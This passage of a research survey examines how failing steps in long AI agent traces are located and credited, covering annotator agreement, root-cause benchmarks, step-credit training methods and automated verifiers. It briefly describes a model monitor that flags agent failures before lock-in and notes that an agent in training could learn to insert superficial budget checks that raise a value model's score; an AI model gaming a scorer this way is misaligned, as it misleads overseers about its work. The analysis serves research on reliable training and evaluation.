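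The traces in *LongRCA Bench* are much longer, with an average of 156 steps. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labeled them, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. For 294 traces, two or three students gave independent labels, which makes 310 pairs of labels. The two students in a pair chose the same step 40.3% of the time and came within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

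Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. The students more often disagreed about which mistake had made the run fail. Pairs that blamed the same agent chose the same step 59% of the time, compared with 3.8% for pairs that blamed different agents. Half of the pairs that blamed different agents chose steps at least 42 apart.

In a trial round on 100 traces, pairs of students from the same group had chosen the same step 24.7% of the time. The team then improved how they searched the logs and recorded evidence, but kept the same definition of the failing step. Agreement rose to 40.3%, which suggests that some of the early disagreement came from poor searching, although the second set of traces may also have been easier.

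### Why one study reports a kappa of 0.94

*Failure as a Process* used two annotators for each of its 1,184 failed runs and reports kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. Some of these kappas measure agreement on labels that don't involve finding a step. For example, a kappa of 0.83 is for the type of cause, such as a false assumption or a gap in the agent's knowledge. The paper doesn't specify which label the 0.78 is for.

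The highest figure, at least 0.94, does cover the three steps marked in each run: the decisive error, the point of lock-in and the first visible sign. But it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty between the two annotators / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa penalizes two answers more the further apart they are, and one common version uses the squared distance. Suppose the steps that annotators mark have a standard deviation of 15 across all runs. Two answers paired at random would then have an average penalty of 2 × 15², or 450. Two annotators who never chose the same step, but always chose steps exactly five apart, would have an average penalty of 25 and a weighted kappa of 1 − 25/450, or 0.94.

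Another, stricter version uses the plain distance. If random pairs of answers are 15 steps apart on average, a weighted kappa of 0.94 in this version means the annotators were 0.9 steps apart on average. The paper doesn't state which version it used or how often the annotators chose exactly the same step, so its 0.94 can't be compared with the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench*.

The annotators also reviewed the same draft labels from Claude Opus 4.6. If both accept a draft label, they agree whether or not it is right. For example, if both kept the draft's step in 80% of runs and agreed on 40% of the rest, about the same rate as the students, they would agree on 88% of all runs.

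The draft may usually have been right, in which case the high agreement reflects correct labels. The paper does not report two figures that would help to settle this: how often the annotators changed the draft, and how well they agreed on runs they labelled without one.

The students who labelled *LongRCA Bench* also had help from a model, but DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview only summarised what happened in each part of the log, without judging what had gone wrong. The summaries therefore didn't give two students an answer to agree on, though both could still miss an error that the summaries left out.

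### Comparing the five studies

| Study | Average length | Traces with more than one independent label | Help for annotators | Result for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 22 steps | Not stated | Written guidelines | 15–30% of labels uncertain |
| Chen and colleagues | 21 or 29 model calls in two of the three systems | Not stated | Complete inputs and outputs | Alpha 0.64 |
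| Li and colleagues | 20 to 44 steps, depending on the agent software | Random 15% | Reference solutions and a working environment | Kappa 0.73 |
| *Failure as a Process* | 42 steps | All 1,184 | Labels drafted by a model | Weighted kappa of at least 0.94 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 156 steps | 294 | Summaries written by a model | Same step in 40.3% of pairs |

Three of these results are roughly comparable. People choosing one step out of many rarely agree by chance, so an ordinary kappa is close to the share of traces on which they choose the same step. The students' 40.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.40. If each coding trace had one critical step, Li's team chose the same one in about three-quarters of cases. The TraceElephant annotators did so in about two-thirds, if the study's alpha gives no credit for near misses. The students therefore agreed considerably less often than the annotators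 in the other two studies.

One likely reason is the length of the traces, because a longer trace contains more mistakes to choose from. The students also had less time per step, about 13 seconds (35 minutes for 156 steps) compared with about 75 seconds in Who&When. This comparison is rough because studies count steps differently, but it suggests that the students had to skim. They might disagree less if they had two hours per trace.

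Several other differences could matter as much as length. Li's team applied guidelines they had written themselves, and knew what a correct solution looked like. They also had a rule for how to search, which was to work backwards from a failed test. *LongRCA Bench* defines only what annotators should find, and a travel plan may not come with a failing test to start from.

Chen and colleagues judged at least 21% of the logs in Who&When too incomplete to show the cause of failure reliably. Two people reading such a log have to guess, and they may disagree or make the same wrong guess.

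The choice of traces can also raise or lower agreement. Li's team drew its double-labelled traces at random, but *LongRCA Bench* doesn't explain why 294 traces received several labels and 747 received only one. If difficult traces were more likely to get a second label, 40.3% understates how often the students would agree on a typical trace. Zhang's team left most of one system's GAIA runs out of Who&When because the long logs were too complex to annotate, which could have raised agreement. No study had the same people label short and long traces under the same conditions, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from length alone.

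### How often models find the same step

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in the log of a failed run. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best method found the labelled step 14.2% of the time. A random guess in a 10-step log would be right 10% of the time, and some methods did worse than chance.

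Newer models do much better on those logs. *LongRCA Bench* tested the same three methods and two later ones on Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These five methods found the labelled step between 30.4% and 36.4% of the time, and the paper's own method found it 41.8% of the time.

More complete logs also help. On TraceElephant, GPT-4o found the failing step 30.3% of the time when it could look up what each component had read and written. Accuracy fell to 17% when Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and the description of the system. With full logs, correcting a suspected step and rerunning the agent raised accuracy to 33.3%. In all three cases, GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the task or the test results. Without them, accuracy was 26.1% from the log alone, and reruns raised it by only 1.5 points, to 27.6%.

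The long traces in *LongRCA Bench* are harder. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the labelled step in 7.6% of the 1,140 traces when it read each log in one go. ECHO, in which several model analysts vote on the answer, reached 13.2%, and RCTA, the benchmark's own method, reached 24.1%. Random guessing would find the step less than 1% of the time in a trace of typical length.

RCTA breaks the search into smaller tasks. The model summarises the log in segments of up to 80 steps and lists the suspicious steps in each. RCTA then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of these steps, along with any earlier instructions to the agent that the log contains. The model then decides whether the mistake was already in those instructions or was made by the agent carrying them out. In the earlier example, where a planning agent passes on the wrong hotel price, RCTA would show the model both the booking and the instruction.

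The team also tested stronger models on a fixed set of 200 traces, 40 from each task source. The table shows how often three of the methods found the labelled step.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 7.5% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| ECHO | 13.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| RCTA | 27.0% | 30.0% | 31.5% |

Using a stronger model made a large difference when the model read the whole log at once, but little difference with RCTA. The gap between 27% and 30% is only six traces and could be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, replacing the simplest method with RCTA added 13 points.

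Models were better at naming the agent at fault than at finding the failing step, but their scores can mislead without a baseline. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each source would have been right 40.3% of the time. RCTA was right 51.1% of the time on the full benchmark, and the other five methods all scored below 40.3%.

Li and colleagues score models on a set of wrong steps instead of a single one. Precision is the share of the steps the model names that are in the set, and recall is the share of the set that the model names. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-5 had an F1 of 18.8% with raw logs and 48.0% with a tool that arranges the log as a tree and separates steps that change something from steps that only gather information. Because a model gets credit for finding part of the set, the 48% isn't directly comparable with the 24% on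 *LongRCA Bench*.

### What makes the step hard to find

The first visible problem often comes well after the mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, half of the failed runs had gone wrong by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing an error, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing in the log looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder wasn't a project. Someone who starts from that message has to go back 21 steps to find the mistake.

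Models have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues divided each run by the Magentic-One team of agents into three equal parts. The model found the labelled step 52% of the time when it was in the last part, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning errors often cause no visible trouble until later work fails.

RCTA's developers examined its errors on the 200-trace set and found that the excerpts given to the model included the labelled step in 63% of traces, but the model chose that step in only 28%. Better search would help with the 37% of traces where the step was missing, but in many others the model was given the step and chose a different one.

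All six methods in *LongRCA Bench* score lower on longer traces. Reading the whole log at once found the failing step in 21.4% of traces with up to 63 steps, but in only 1.9% of those with more than 220. RCTA's score fell from 34.8% to 23.6% across the same two groups. The longer traces also come from different kinds of task, so length may not explain the whole decline.

Noticing a failure while the agent is still working is even harder. *Failure as a Process* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the agent had already passed the point of lock-in. The model caught 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. When it flagged a failure, it was right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, early enough to help.

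Giving the monitor the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them. The monitor caught 3% of those failures without the requirements and 22% with them. A person who doesn't know what the user asked for would have the same problem.

Using a model also doesn't remove inconsistency. When RCTA was run three times on the same 30 traces, any two runs chose the same step in only 50% to 57% of them, even though the model's final decision was set to be as predictable as possible. That may be somewhat better than the 40.3% agreement between students, but 30 traces are too few to be sure. A developer who uses such a method to assign blame would penalise different steps depending on which run she used.

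### What a score means when people disagree

A model's accuracy on these benchmarks is the share of traces on which it picks the step that the human labeled. If the label is wrong, a model that finds the real failing step is scored as incorrect.

Even a perfect model might match a randomly chosen student only about 63% of the time. This estimate assumes that each failed trace has one correct step, that each student finds it with the same probability q, and that two students who are wrong rarely choose the same wrong step. Two students then agree with probability of about q², so an agreement rate of 40.3% gives a q of about 63%.

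On the 294 traces with several human labels, RCTA matched a randomly chosen student's label 23.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, it would have been right about 37% of the time (0.235/0.635), so its low score would partly reflect the students' mistakes.

The final labels are evidence against this explanation. Two experts reviewed the disagreements and chose an answer for each. If the experts had mostly corrected the students' mistakes, RCTA should have scored higher against the final labels, up to 37%, but it scored 21.8%. All six methods did slightly worse against the final labels than against the students' labels.

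There are at least two possible reasons. The same steps may have misled both the models and the students, in which case some of the 23.5% consists of shared mistakes and the low score is fair. Or some traces may have several defensible answers, and the experts' choice between them may be partly arbitrary, which would make the score too harsh. In the trip-planning trace described earlier, the official answer is step 73, so step 74 would score no better than step 200, even though it is also defensible.

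Disputed labels can still show which method is better. The team scored the six methods 10,000 times, each time picking one human label at random for every one of the 294 traces, and RCTA always came first. That is good evidence that RCTA beats the other methods on these traces, but it doesn't show how often RCTA finds the real cause.

Consensus labels keep only one answer per trace, so this uncertainty is lost. A label that two students chose independently looks the same as one that the experts settled after a disagreement. The experts also resolved the agent and the step separately, so the two parts of a final label can come from different people. Before release, the team removed 60 of 1,200 traces because the cause remained unclear, a label was invalid or the evidence was too weak. Removing them makes the labels more reliable but leaves out some of the hardest cases a developer would meet.

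A developer could instead keep the disagreement and split the penalty between steps. If two annotators blame step 9 of the hotel booking and a third blames step 22, step 9 could receive two-thirds of the penalty and step 22 one-third. This would require several labels per trace, each taking half an hour or more. *LongRCA Bench* mentions another dataset, MP-Bench, which allows several plausible failing steps in the same run.

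At current scores, a developer who in training penalised only the step named by RCTA would miss the labelled step in about three out of four failed runs. Extending the penalty to the five steps on either side would include the labelled step 37.4% of the time, but would also penalise up to ten other steps. That is still fewer than the 156 steps GRPO would penalise equally. However, if the labelled step lies outside the window, the actual mistake goes unpenalised.

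### Testing a diagnosis without step labels

Researchers who insert an error into a run already know which step failed, so they don't need people to find it. *LongRCA Bench* describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs with inserted errors, of which people reviewed only 100. The runs average 7.5 steps, so they are a poor test of finding errors in long traces. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones agents make naturally.

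FAMAS, a method described in the same paper, reruns a failed task many times and uses statistics from all the runs to rank the actions by how suspicious they are. It needs no human step labels, but its reliability is uncertain because Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce FAMAS and three other methods, including ECHO, and could not match the published results.

Another way to judge a diagnosis is to test whether it helps the agent. Li and colleagues took failed runs, gave the agent their tool's diagnosis as a hint, and let it try again with the same step and token limits. Success rates rose for every model they tested. Producing the diagnosis took an extra 5,200 to 8,400 tokens on average, which they did not count towards those limits.

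Testing whether a hint based on the diagnosis helps the agent succeed is more practical than comparing the diagnosis with a disputed label, because a developer ultimately wants the agent to complete the task. But a hint can help without identifying the right step. A warning to check the file paths might make the run succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong about which command caused the failure. Giving some agents a hint about a randomly chosen step would show how much of the improvement depends on finding the right one.

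## Estimating the value of each step without human labels

A developer can also compute an estimate of how much each step contributed. Some methods rerun the agent from points inside a trace, some compare many runs of the same task, and some train or prompt a model to score the steps. None of these methods needs people to label steps, but most need a judgment of the final result, and any errors in that judgment carry over to the step estimates.

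### Continuing the run from each step

The most direct method is to measure the chances of success, which were assumed in the hotel booking example. The developer saves the state of the agent and its environment before each step, then has the agent finish the task several times from each saved state. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success at that point. A step's credit is the share after it minus the share before it. The state after step 9 is also the state before step 10, so the same continuations can be used to calculate credit for both steps.

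Zhang describes two uses of this idea in mathematics. Math-Shepherd labels a step correct if enough of the continuations from it reach the right answer. VinePPO uses the success rates directly in training. In the same study, it beat standard PPO, which relies on a trained value network, on two maths benchmarks. Mathematics suits the method because the state is little more than the text written so far, and a program can check the answer.

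For an agent, the computation required rises quickly. Suppose a developer runs eight continuations from every step of a 40-step trace, and each continuation takes 20 steps on average. That comes to 40 × 8 × 20 = 6,400 steps, 160 times as many as in the original run.

The estimates are still rough. When the true success rate is near one half, a rate based on eight continuations has a standard error of √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.25. The most damaging step in the hotel booking, the missed budget check at step 22, cut the chance of success from 45% to 8%, but even that drop is less than two standard errors. For a step that changes the chance by five percentage points, the developer would need about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it to make the difference twice its standard error.

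Training can tolerate noisier estimates of step values than diagnosis can. Random sampling errors average out over thousands of steps, so a developer can train on estimates too rough to identify which step ruined a particular run.

She can also check fewer points. Running eight continuations from the start of each ten-step segment of the hotel booking takes 8 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 800 steps, 20 times as many as the original run. This shows her which segment went wrong, but not which step within it.

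Restoring the state is often harder than paying for the continuations. According to Zhang, resetting an agent's environment can take from seconds to minutes. At 30 seconds per reset, the 320 continuations above would need 2 hours and 40 minutes of machine time for resets alone, for one trace. A coding agent's files are easy to copy and restore, but a sent email can't be taken back, and running the hotel agent eight times from step 20 on the live site could leave the traveller with eight bookings. A room may also sell out before a continuation starts, which would distort the comparison. A simulated hotel site avoids both problems, but its results apply to the real site only as far as the simulation is accurate.

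### Searching by halves

If one mistake ruined the run, the developer can find it without testing every step by running continuations from the middle. If they succeed about as often as runs from the start, the mistake must come later, and if they mostly fail, it came earlier. She then tests the middle of the remaining half, and keeps halving until she finds the mistake. For a 40-step run, she needs at most six tests. With eight continuations per test, that takes about 960 steps, or 24 times the original run, compared with 160 times for testing every step. Zhang describes OmegaPRM, a method for labelling steps in mathematics, as using this kind of divide-and-conquer strategy.

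The search works well when the chance of success drops sharply once and stays down. In the hotel booking it drops three times, from 70% to 45%, then to 8%, then to zero, so the result depends on what counts as "mostly fail". The search returns step 9 with a cutoff of 60%, step 22 with a cutoff of 30%, and step 31 if the rule requires that no continuation succeeds.

Chance can also send the search the wrong way. Suppose the developer treats a point as sound if at least five of its eight continuations succeed. After step 20, the run has already gone wrong and the true success rate is 45%, but there is still a 26% chance that five or more continuations will succeed. The search would then move to steps 21 to 40 and could no longer find step 9. Running more continuations at the first few tests reduces this risk, because a mistake there rules out the most steps.

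The search can fail even without bad luck if the agent makes a mistake, repairs it, and makes another. The chance of success falls, recovers and falls again. If the middle step tested is in the first dip, the search leads back to the repaired mistake, even though the later one ruined the run.

### Comparing runs that reach the same state

GRPO already makes the agent attempt each task several times, though it gives every step in a run the same credit. If several attempts pass through the same state and then act differently, their results show something about those actions without any extra runs. GiGPO, a method from 2025, groups steps in this way. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *BLPO*, use a version that first averages the results of identical actions:

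local credit of an action = (mean return after this action − mean return of all visits to this state) / standard deviation of those returns

The return is the reward collected from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose six attempts at the hotel booking open the same listing. Three record the correct price and two of those succeed, while the three that record the wrong price all fail. If we ignore the discount for later rewards, the mean return is 0.67 for the correct price and 0 for the wrong one. The overall mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.52. Recording the correct price therefore gets a credit of +0.65, and recording the wrong one gets −0.65.

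But three runs on each side is a small sample. If correct readings lead to success 40% of the time and mistaken ones 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, the runs that misread the price will do better by chance about 7% of the time. The two sides will tie about 27% of the time, and then neither action will get any local credit.

Chen and colleagues show two useful actions that received negative local credit. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent picked up the remote control it had to move. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it selected the blanket size the customer had asked for. The shopping run later failed, but choosing the size was still necessary.

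BLPO corrects such cases using evidence from other tasks. Hand-written rules summarise how far the agent has got and what each action is for, so picking up the remote control counts as the same kind of action as picking up a CD or a roll of toilet paper in another task. The method measures each return against the average for its own task and observation, so that actions from easy tasks don't look better than they are. It keeps running averages across training updates and gives less weight to comparisons based on little data. In both examples, the combined step credit became positive. The evidence from other tasks stayed positive when the team left out the current task, so the correction didn't depend on the run it was correcting.

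Late in training, 52.1% of ALFWorld decisions and 22.1% of WebShop decisions got credit from the wider comparison but none from the local one. Without the wider comparison, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 68.5% of WebShop tasks, compared with 74.0% for the full method. Restricting the running averages to a single task was worse than leaving them out, at 67.0%, which suggests that the benefit comes from the other tasks' data. The extra calculation adds little time, as computing credit took 2.1 seconds of an update that lasted about 350 seconds.

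The team's comparison with older methods is less secure, because it copied those scores from an earlier paper. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, took theirs from a different one. The two tables give very different results for the same model on the same benchmark:

| Share of WebShop tasks completed, 1.5-billion-parameter model | GRPO | GiGPO | Gain from step credit |
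|---|---|---|---|
| Table in Chen and colleagues | 56.8% | 66.5% | 9.7 points |
| Table in Huo and colleagues | 71.4% | 73.8% | 2.5 points |

Most of the difference comes from how well GRPO did. On ALFWorld, GiGPO is 17 and 13 points ahead in the same two tables, so its advantage there looks more reliable.

Huo and colleagues add a simpler signal to the grouped comparison, taken from the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You pick up" counts in its favour. A string of unhelpful replies also counts against the agent. The method multiplies each step's return by a weight based on these signals. In a successful hotel booking, a failed search for tram times would get less credit than the steps around it, which seems right. In a failed booking with a reward of zero, every return is zero whatever the weight, so the method can't single out step 9.

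A more basic weakness of grouping is that two runs can show the same page after different histories. One agent may reach the payment page with the right dates and another with the wrong ones. If the page doesn't display the dates, comparing the agents' next actions will mix the effect of those actions with the effect of the earlier mistake. HGPO, another method in this family, also matches recent history, but stricter matching leaves fewer runs to compare. In long traces full of free text, exact matches after the first few steps may be rare. BLPO's summaries make matches easier to find, but someone has to write new rules for each environment.

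### Predicting success from a partial trace

A third approach trains a model to estimate the chance of success from the trace so far. The trained model can score every step without running the agent again. A step's credit is how much it changes the prediction. If the model predicted the true chances in the hotel booking, steps 9, 22 and 31 would share the full drop from 70% to zero, and the harmless tram search would get no credit.

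One way to train such a model is to label partial traces with success rates from continuations, which brings back the cost of running them. AgentPRM, which Zhang describes, instead learns from ordinary runs by adjusting each prediction towards the next one:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (reward + discount × next prediction − old prediction)

If one step's prediction is 0.70 and the next step's is 0.45, the update lowers the first to 0.675, assuming a learning rate of 0.1, no reward yet and no discount. Over many runs, these updates pass information about the final result back to earlier steps. Zhang reports that AgentPRM needed about an eighth as much data as training on labels from continuations. However, each prediction is trained partly on other predictions and can inherit their errors.

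SPA-RL uses a very small scoring model that predicts progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and credits each step with the increase in that prediction. SWEET-RL gives its scoring model information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. For the hotel booking, that could be the true price of the stay, which would make the mistake at step 9 much easier to spot.

A trained value network doesn't guarantee better results. In the scores that Chen and colleagues collected, PPO did worse than GRPO with the smaller model, at 54.4% against 72.8% on ALFWorld and 51.5% against 56.8% on WebShop. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the two methods scored about the same.

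The larger problem is that the model may predict success well without identifying which steps caused it. If careful agents usually check the budget, traces with a budget check will succeed more often, and the model may raise its prediction whenever a check appears. The agent at step 22 would then get credit for a check that compared the wrong number with the limit. An agent in training could learn to add such checks because they raise its score. The model also becomes outdated as the agent changes, just as a reward model trained on human ratings does.

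### Grading a finished trace with a rubric

A model that reads the whole trace can grade the steps in hindsight. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks that have no automatic check of success. Its judge reads the finished trace but is not told whether the task succeeded.

The judge first proposes criteria from the task and from each of six attempts at it. The method merges these into one list and drops every criterion that all the attempts passed. For each attempt, the judge then marks each remaining criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. The reward for a run with p passes and f failures is

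reward = (p − f) / (p + f)

GRPO turns these rewards into one advantage per run, and DRACO redistributes it over the steps without changing the total. DRACO measures a step's quality as the share of the criteria citing it that passed. When the run's advantage is positive, higher-quality steps get more of the credit, and when it is negative, lower-quality steps get more of the blame. Steps that no criterion cites receive the average quality of the cited steps.

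Suppose the failed hotel booking has an advantage of −0.58 and its steps are equally long. The judge fails two criteria, citing the misread price at step 9 and the overpayment at step 31. It passes a third, "checks the plan against the budget", and cites step 22. The average quality is one third, and the redistributed advantages are:

| Step | Quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 9, misread price | 0 | −0.87 |
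| 22, budget check | 1 | 0 |
| 31, overpayment | 0 | −0.87 |
| Each of the other 37 steps | 1/3 | −0.58 |

The two steps that the judge blamed receive 1.5 times as much blame as under GRPO, but the 37 uncited steps receive no less than under GRPO. The judge did not blame step 22, which lowered the chance of success the most, because checking the budget looks sensible. A judge with the card statement might have looked at that check more closely.

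Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which programs test whether the agent has done its task. They used those tests only for evaluation, except in one comparison run that trained on the results. The model solved 69.4% of the standard test tasks before training and 85.3% after, a gain of 15.9 points. The fairest baseline for the step credit uses the same method and the same kind of rubric but gives every step equal credit. It reached 82.1%, so step credit added 3.2 of the 15.9 points. Training on random rewards also raised the score, to 74.0%, so part of the gain may have little to do with the quality of the reward.

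Step credit helped only when the criteria were specific to the task. With one fixed rubric for all tasks, step credit added 0.8 points on the standard test. On a harder test with unfamiliar apps, it reduced the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts from 45.6% to 41.9%. A general criterion gives the judge little reason to cite one step over another.

The judge, GPT-5.4, cost $1,607 for 100 updates. Each update used 16 tasks with six attempts each, so grading cost about 17 cents per trace, compared with $12.66 for a human pass over a trace in TRAIL. When the agent's own model did the judging, the cost fell to $316 and the score fell to 81.1%, slightly below what GPT-5.4 achieved with no step credit.

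These results don't show that the judge blamed the right steps. Gandhi and colleagues point out that an agent can improve when credit goes to the wrong steps and may fail to improve when it goes to the right ones. They also didn't compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts. A useful control would keep the rubric and the total credit for each run but choose the cited steps at random.

### Removing a step and replaying the rest

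Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TrajEvolve*, ask the narrower question of whether a successful run needed a given step. They remove the step, along with any later actions that become impossible without it, and replay the remaining actions. They label the step redundant if the task still succeeds and necessary if it fails. They then train a model to predict these labels so they don't have to replay every new trace.

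Removing a step on its own can make an unnecessary step look necessary. In the team's example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, walks to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes out some clothes. The agent didn't need to go to the bathroom and back, but if we remove only the return, it is in the wrong room and can't take the clothes. The method tests the trip to the bathroom first, finds that the return is neither possible nor needed without it, and removes both.

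A 40-step trace needs at most 40 replays. These take much less compute than continuations because the program repeats recorded actions without calling the language model. But they show only whether the same script would have worked without the step, while continuations show how the agent would have responded. During training, the agent gets a smaller reward for a successful run with many redundant steps, and extra credit for necessary steps.

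The method can't test steps that only gather information. Suppose an agent looks up the price of a room and then books it. The booking still works when replayed without the search, because the recorded action already contains what the agent learned. Wen and colleagues therefore label all such steps as necessary. This matters little in ALFWorld and WebShop, where most actions change something. In a successful version of the hotel booking, however, nearly every step before the payment would be labelled necessary, including a pointless search for tram times.

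Replay also starts from a successful run, so the labels don't directly identify the mistake in a failed one. In a failed run, the method gives extra credit to the steps before the first one that is invalid or that the trained model considers redundant. Misreading a price is neither invalid nor redundant, so step 9 would probably receive the extra credit too.

### Correcting a step and continuing

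The hindsight method closest to an experiment starts from a failed attempt and tries to repair it. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model its own incorrect solution to a maths problem and a correct reference solution written by a person. The model looks for the first error and writes a single replacement step. It then continues from the corrected solution without the reference solution.

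The researchers tested this on 334 problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. The success rates show why the choice of comparison matters:

| Starting point for the continuation | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the error | 0.0726% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.0713% | 29 |
| After the proposed correction | 1.56% | 80 |
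| After a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |

Runs continued from before and after the error succeed at almost the same rate, so by that measure the mistake did almost no harm, because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. The success rate after the mistake is about 1.5 percentage points lower than after the correction. When an agent almost never completes a task, only a comparison with a better action can reveal the mistake. Detecting it from ordinary continuations would take an enormous number of runs, and even those might show no difference.

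Because the model writes the correction after reading a complete solution, the correction may not only remove the error but also hint at what to do next. Yang and colleagues discard corrections that contain the final answer, but the ones they keep can still contain a useful idea. The success rate is much lower without the reference solution, which suggests that the solution helps a great deal, whether in finding the error or in deciding how to proceed.

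The model first trains on the correct part of its own attempt followed by the replacement step, then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. The corrections provide a training signal even when every attempt at a problem fails, whereas GRPO provides none in that case. The final model scored nearly 14% higher than the original on a set of olympiad-level problems. That gain includes the effect of the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure the value of the corrections alone.

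An agent developer would need an equivalent of the reference solution, such as a correct itinerary for the trip. She would also have to restore the environment before trying the corrected step, which is easy for a maths problem but impossible for a hotel payment that has already gone through.

### Which methods measure a cause

Under the restored-state definition given earlier, a step's credit is a causal difference between two actions. Zhang separates methods that measure this difference from those that estimate it from logs under extra assumptions, and both from methods that rely on a model's prediction or imagination. By that standard, the approaches above compare as follows:

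| Approach | What it measures | Extra work for a 40-step trace |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations from every step | A causal difference, if the restoration is accurate | 6,400 agent steps |
| Search by halves | Causal differences at the points tested; the final answer assumes one lasting drop | About 960 agent steps |
| Grouped states | A causal difference only if the match covers everything that affected both the action and the result | No extra agent steps |
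| Trained value model | Predicted success | One scoring pass |
| DRACO | A judge's opinion of the steps | About 17 cents at the cost above |
| TrajEvolve labels | Whether the recorded actions work without the step | Up to 40 replays |
| InT | The effect of a proposed correction, at a step chosen by a model | One diagnosis, plus any continuations used to test it |

A prediction can still be useful for training. The developer can test it by restoring a small sample of states and running enough continuations to measure the true differences. If the predicted scores agree with these measurements, she has some reason to trust the scores on other traces of the same kind. Chen and colleagues ran a weaker check that needs no restoration. They used four-fifths of the tasks to estimate which actions were better, then compared the results with the remaining fifth. In all five splits, the estimates with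 the highest confidence agreed with the held-out tasks more often than those with the lowest. This shows that the preferences carry over to other tasks, but the held-out evidence also came from logs.

### How well the studies report their comparisons

Zhang also recorded what each of the 42 papers examined in detail reported about its comparisons. Forty compared their method with a version that gives a whole run a single score, and 39 tested removing the credit method. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget, while 21 matched them in part. Twenty-one gave a figure for the extra computation their method needs, two gave a rough substitute, twelve described it only in words, and six didn't report it.

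Random variation received less attention. Of the 42 papers, only ten trained their models more than once, seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty. The papers aren't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. Two of the newer studies, BLPO and DRACO, also repeated the evaluation but not the training, so their results don't show whether a second training run would produce the same gain of a few points.

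The missing compute figures matter because a developer can always use the same compute to run more attempts. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares many runs with crude credit against fewer runs with precise credit, and suspects that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as traces get longer. For the hotel booking, continuing one trace from every step would take as much compute as 160 more complete attempts. About 30 ordinary attempts are enough to reveal the 30-point effect of misreading the price, as calculated earlier, provided the method can recognise the same decision in different runs. Continuations are easier to justify for decisions that rarely recur, and for tasks where nearly every complete attempt fails but the agent can succeed from a later point.

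## Replacing the rater with an automated verifier

People recommend automated verifiers because human ratings are expensive, inconsistent and poor at identifying the faulty step in a long trace, so a verifier has to do better on all three. Once built, a verifier nearly always costs less to run than human rating. Whether it is also more consistent and better at finding the faulty step depends on the kind of verifier and on what the agent learns about its mistakes during training.

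### Three kinds of verifier

A test suite runs the agent's program on prepared inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In SWE-bench, each problem has some tests that fail until the fault is fixed and others that check that the rest of the program still works. The agent never sees the tests, and its run succeeds only if they all pass. Running them costs little, and the same code usually gets the same result, though some tests fail on a different operating system even when the code is correct. A failed test shows which part of the program is wrong, but not which of the agent's steps caused the fault.

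An end-state check compares the result of the agent's actions with the user's request. For the hotel booking, a script could look up the reservation, confirm the dates and compare the charge with 300 dollars. This requires access to the booking system and the card account, so such checks are easiest on simulated websites. The script returns the same result every time but doesn't point to step 9.

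A model judge reads the trace and marks it against a rubric. It can assess what a script can't, such as whether the travel plan is clear. It costs more than a script, but the 17 cents per trace in DRACO is far less than a human rating costs. It may also reach a different verdict if it reads the same trace again. Unlike the other two, it can identify a faulty step, but models found the labelled step in fewer than a third of the long traces in *LongRCA Bench*.

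| Verifier | Cost per trace | Consistency | Finding the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Very low | High, apart from unreliable tests | Shows what is broken, not which step broke it |
| Check of the end state | Very low | High | One verdict for the whole run |
| Model judge with a rubric | Cents to a few dollars | Can vary between readings | Can name a step, but often the wrong one |

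A consistent verifier can still be wrong. If a script that verifies hotel bookings doesn't check the dates, it will pass every booking for the wrong week, and rerunning it won't reveal the mistake.

### Inside the Universal Verifier

The verifier that Rosset and colleagues built for web agents, which they call the Universal Verifier, is a model judge with a rubric. For the hotel booking, it would work as follows:

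1. It writes the rubric from the traveller's request alone, before any model has read the trace. When a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done.
2. It scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each. With 41 screenshots and three criteria, that takes 123 scores.
3. It marks the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions alone and once with the chosen screenshots, which override the agent's own claims. The agent's notes give 180 dollars, but the payment page shows 360.
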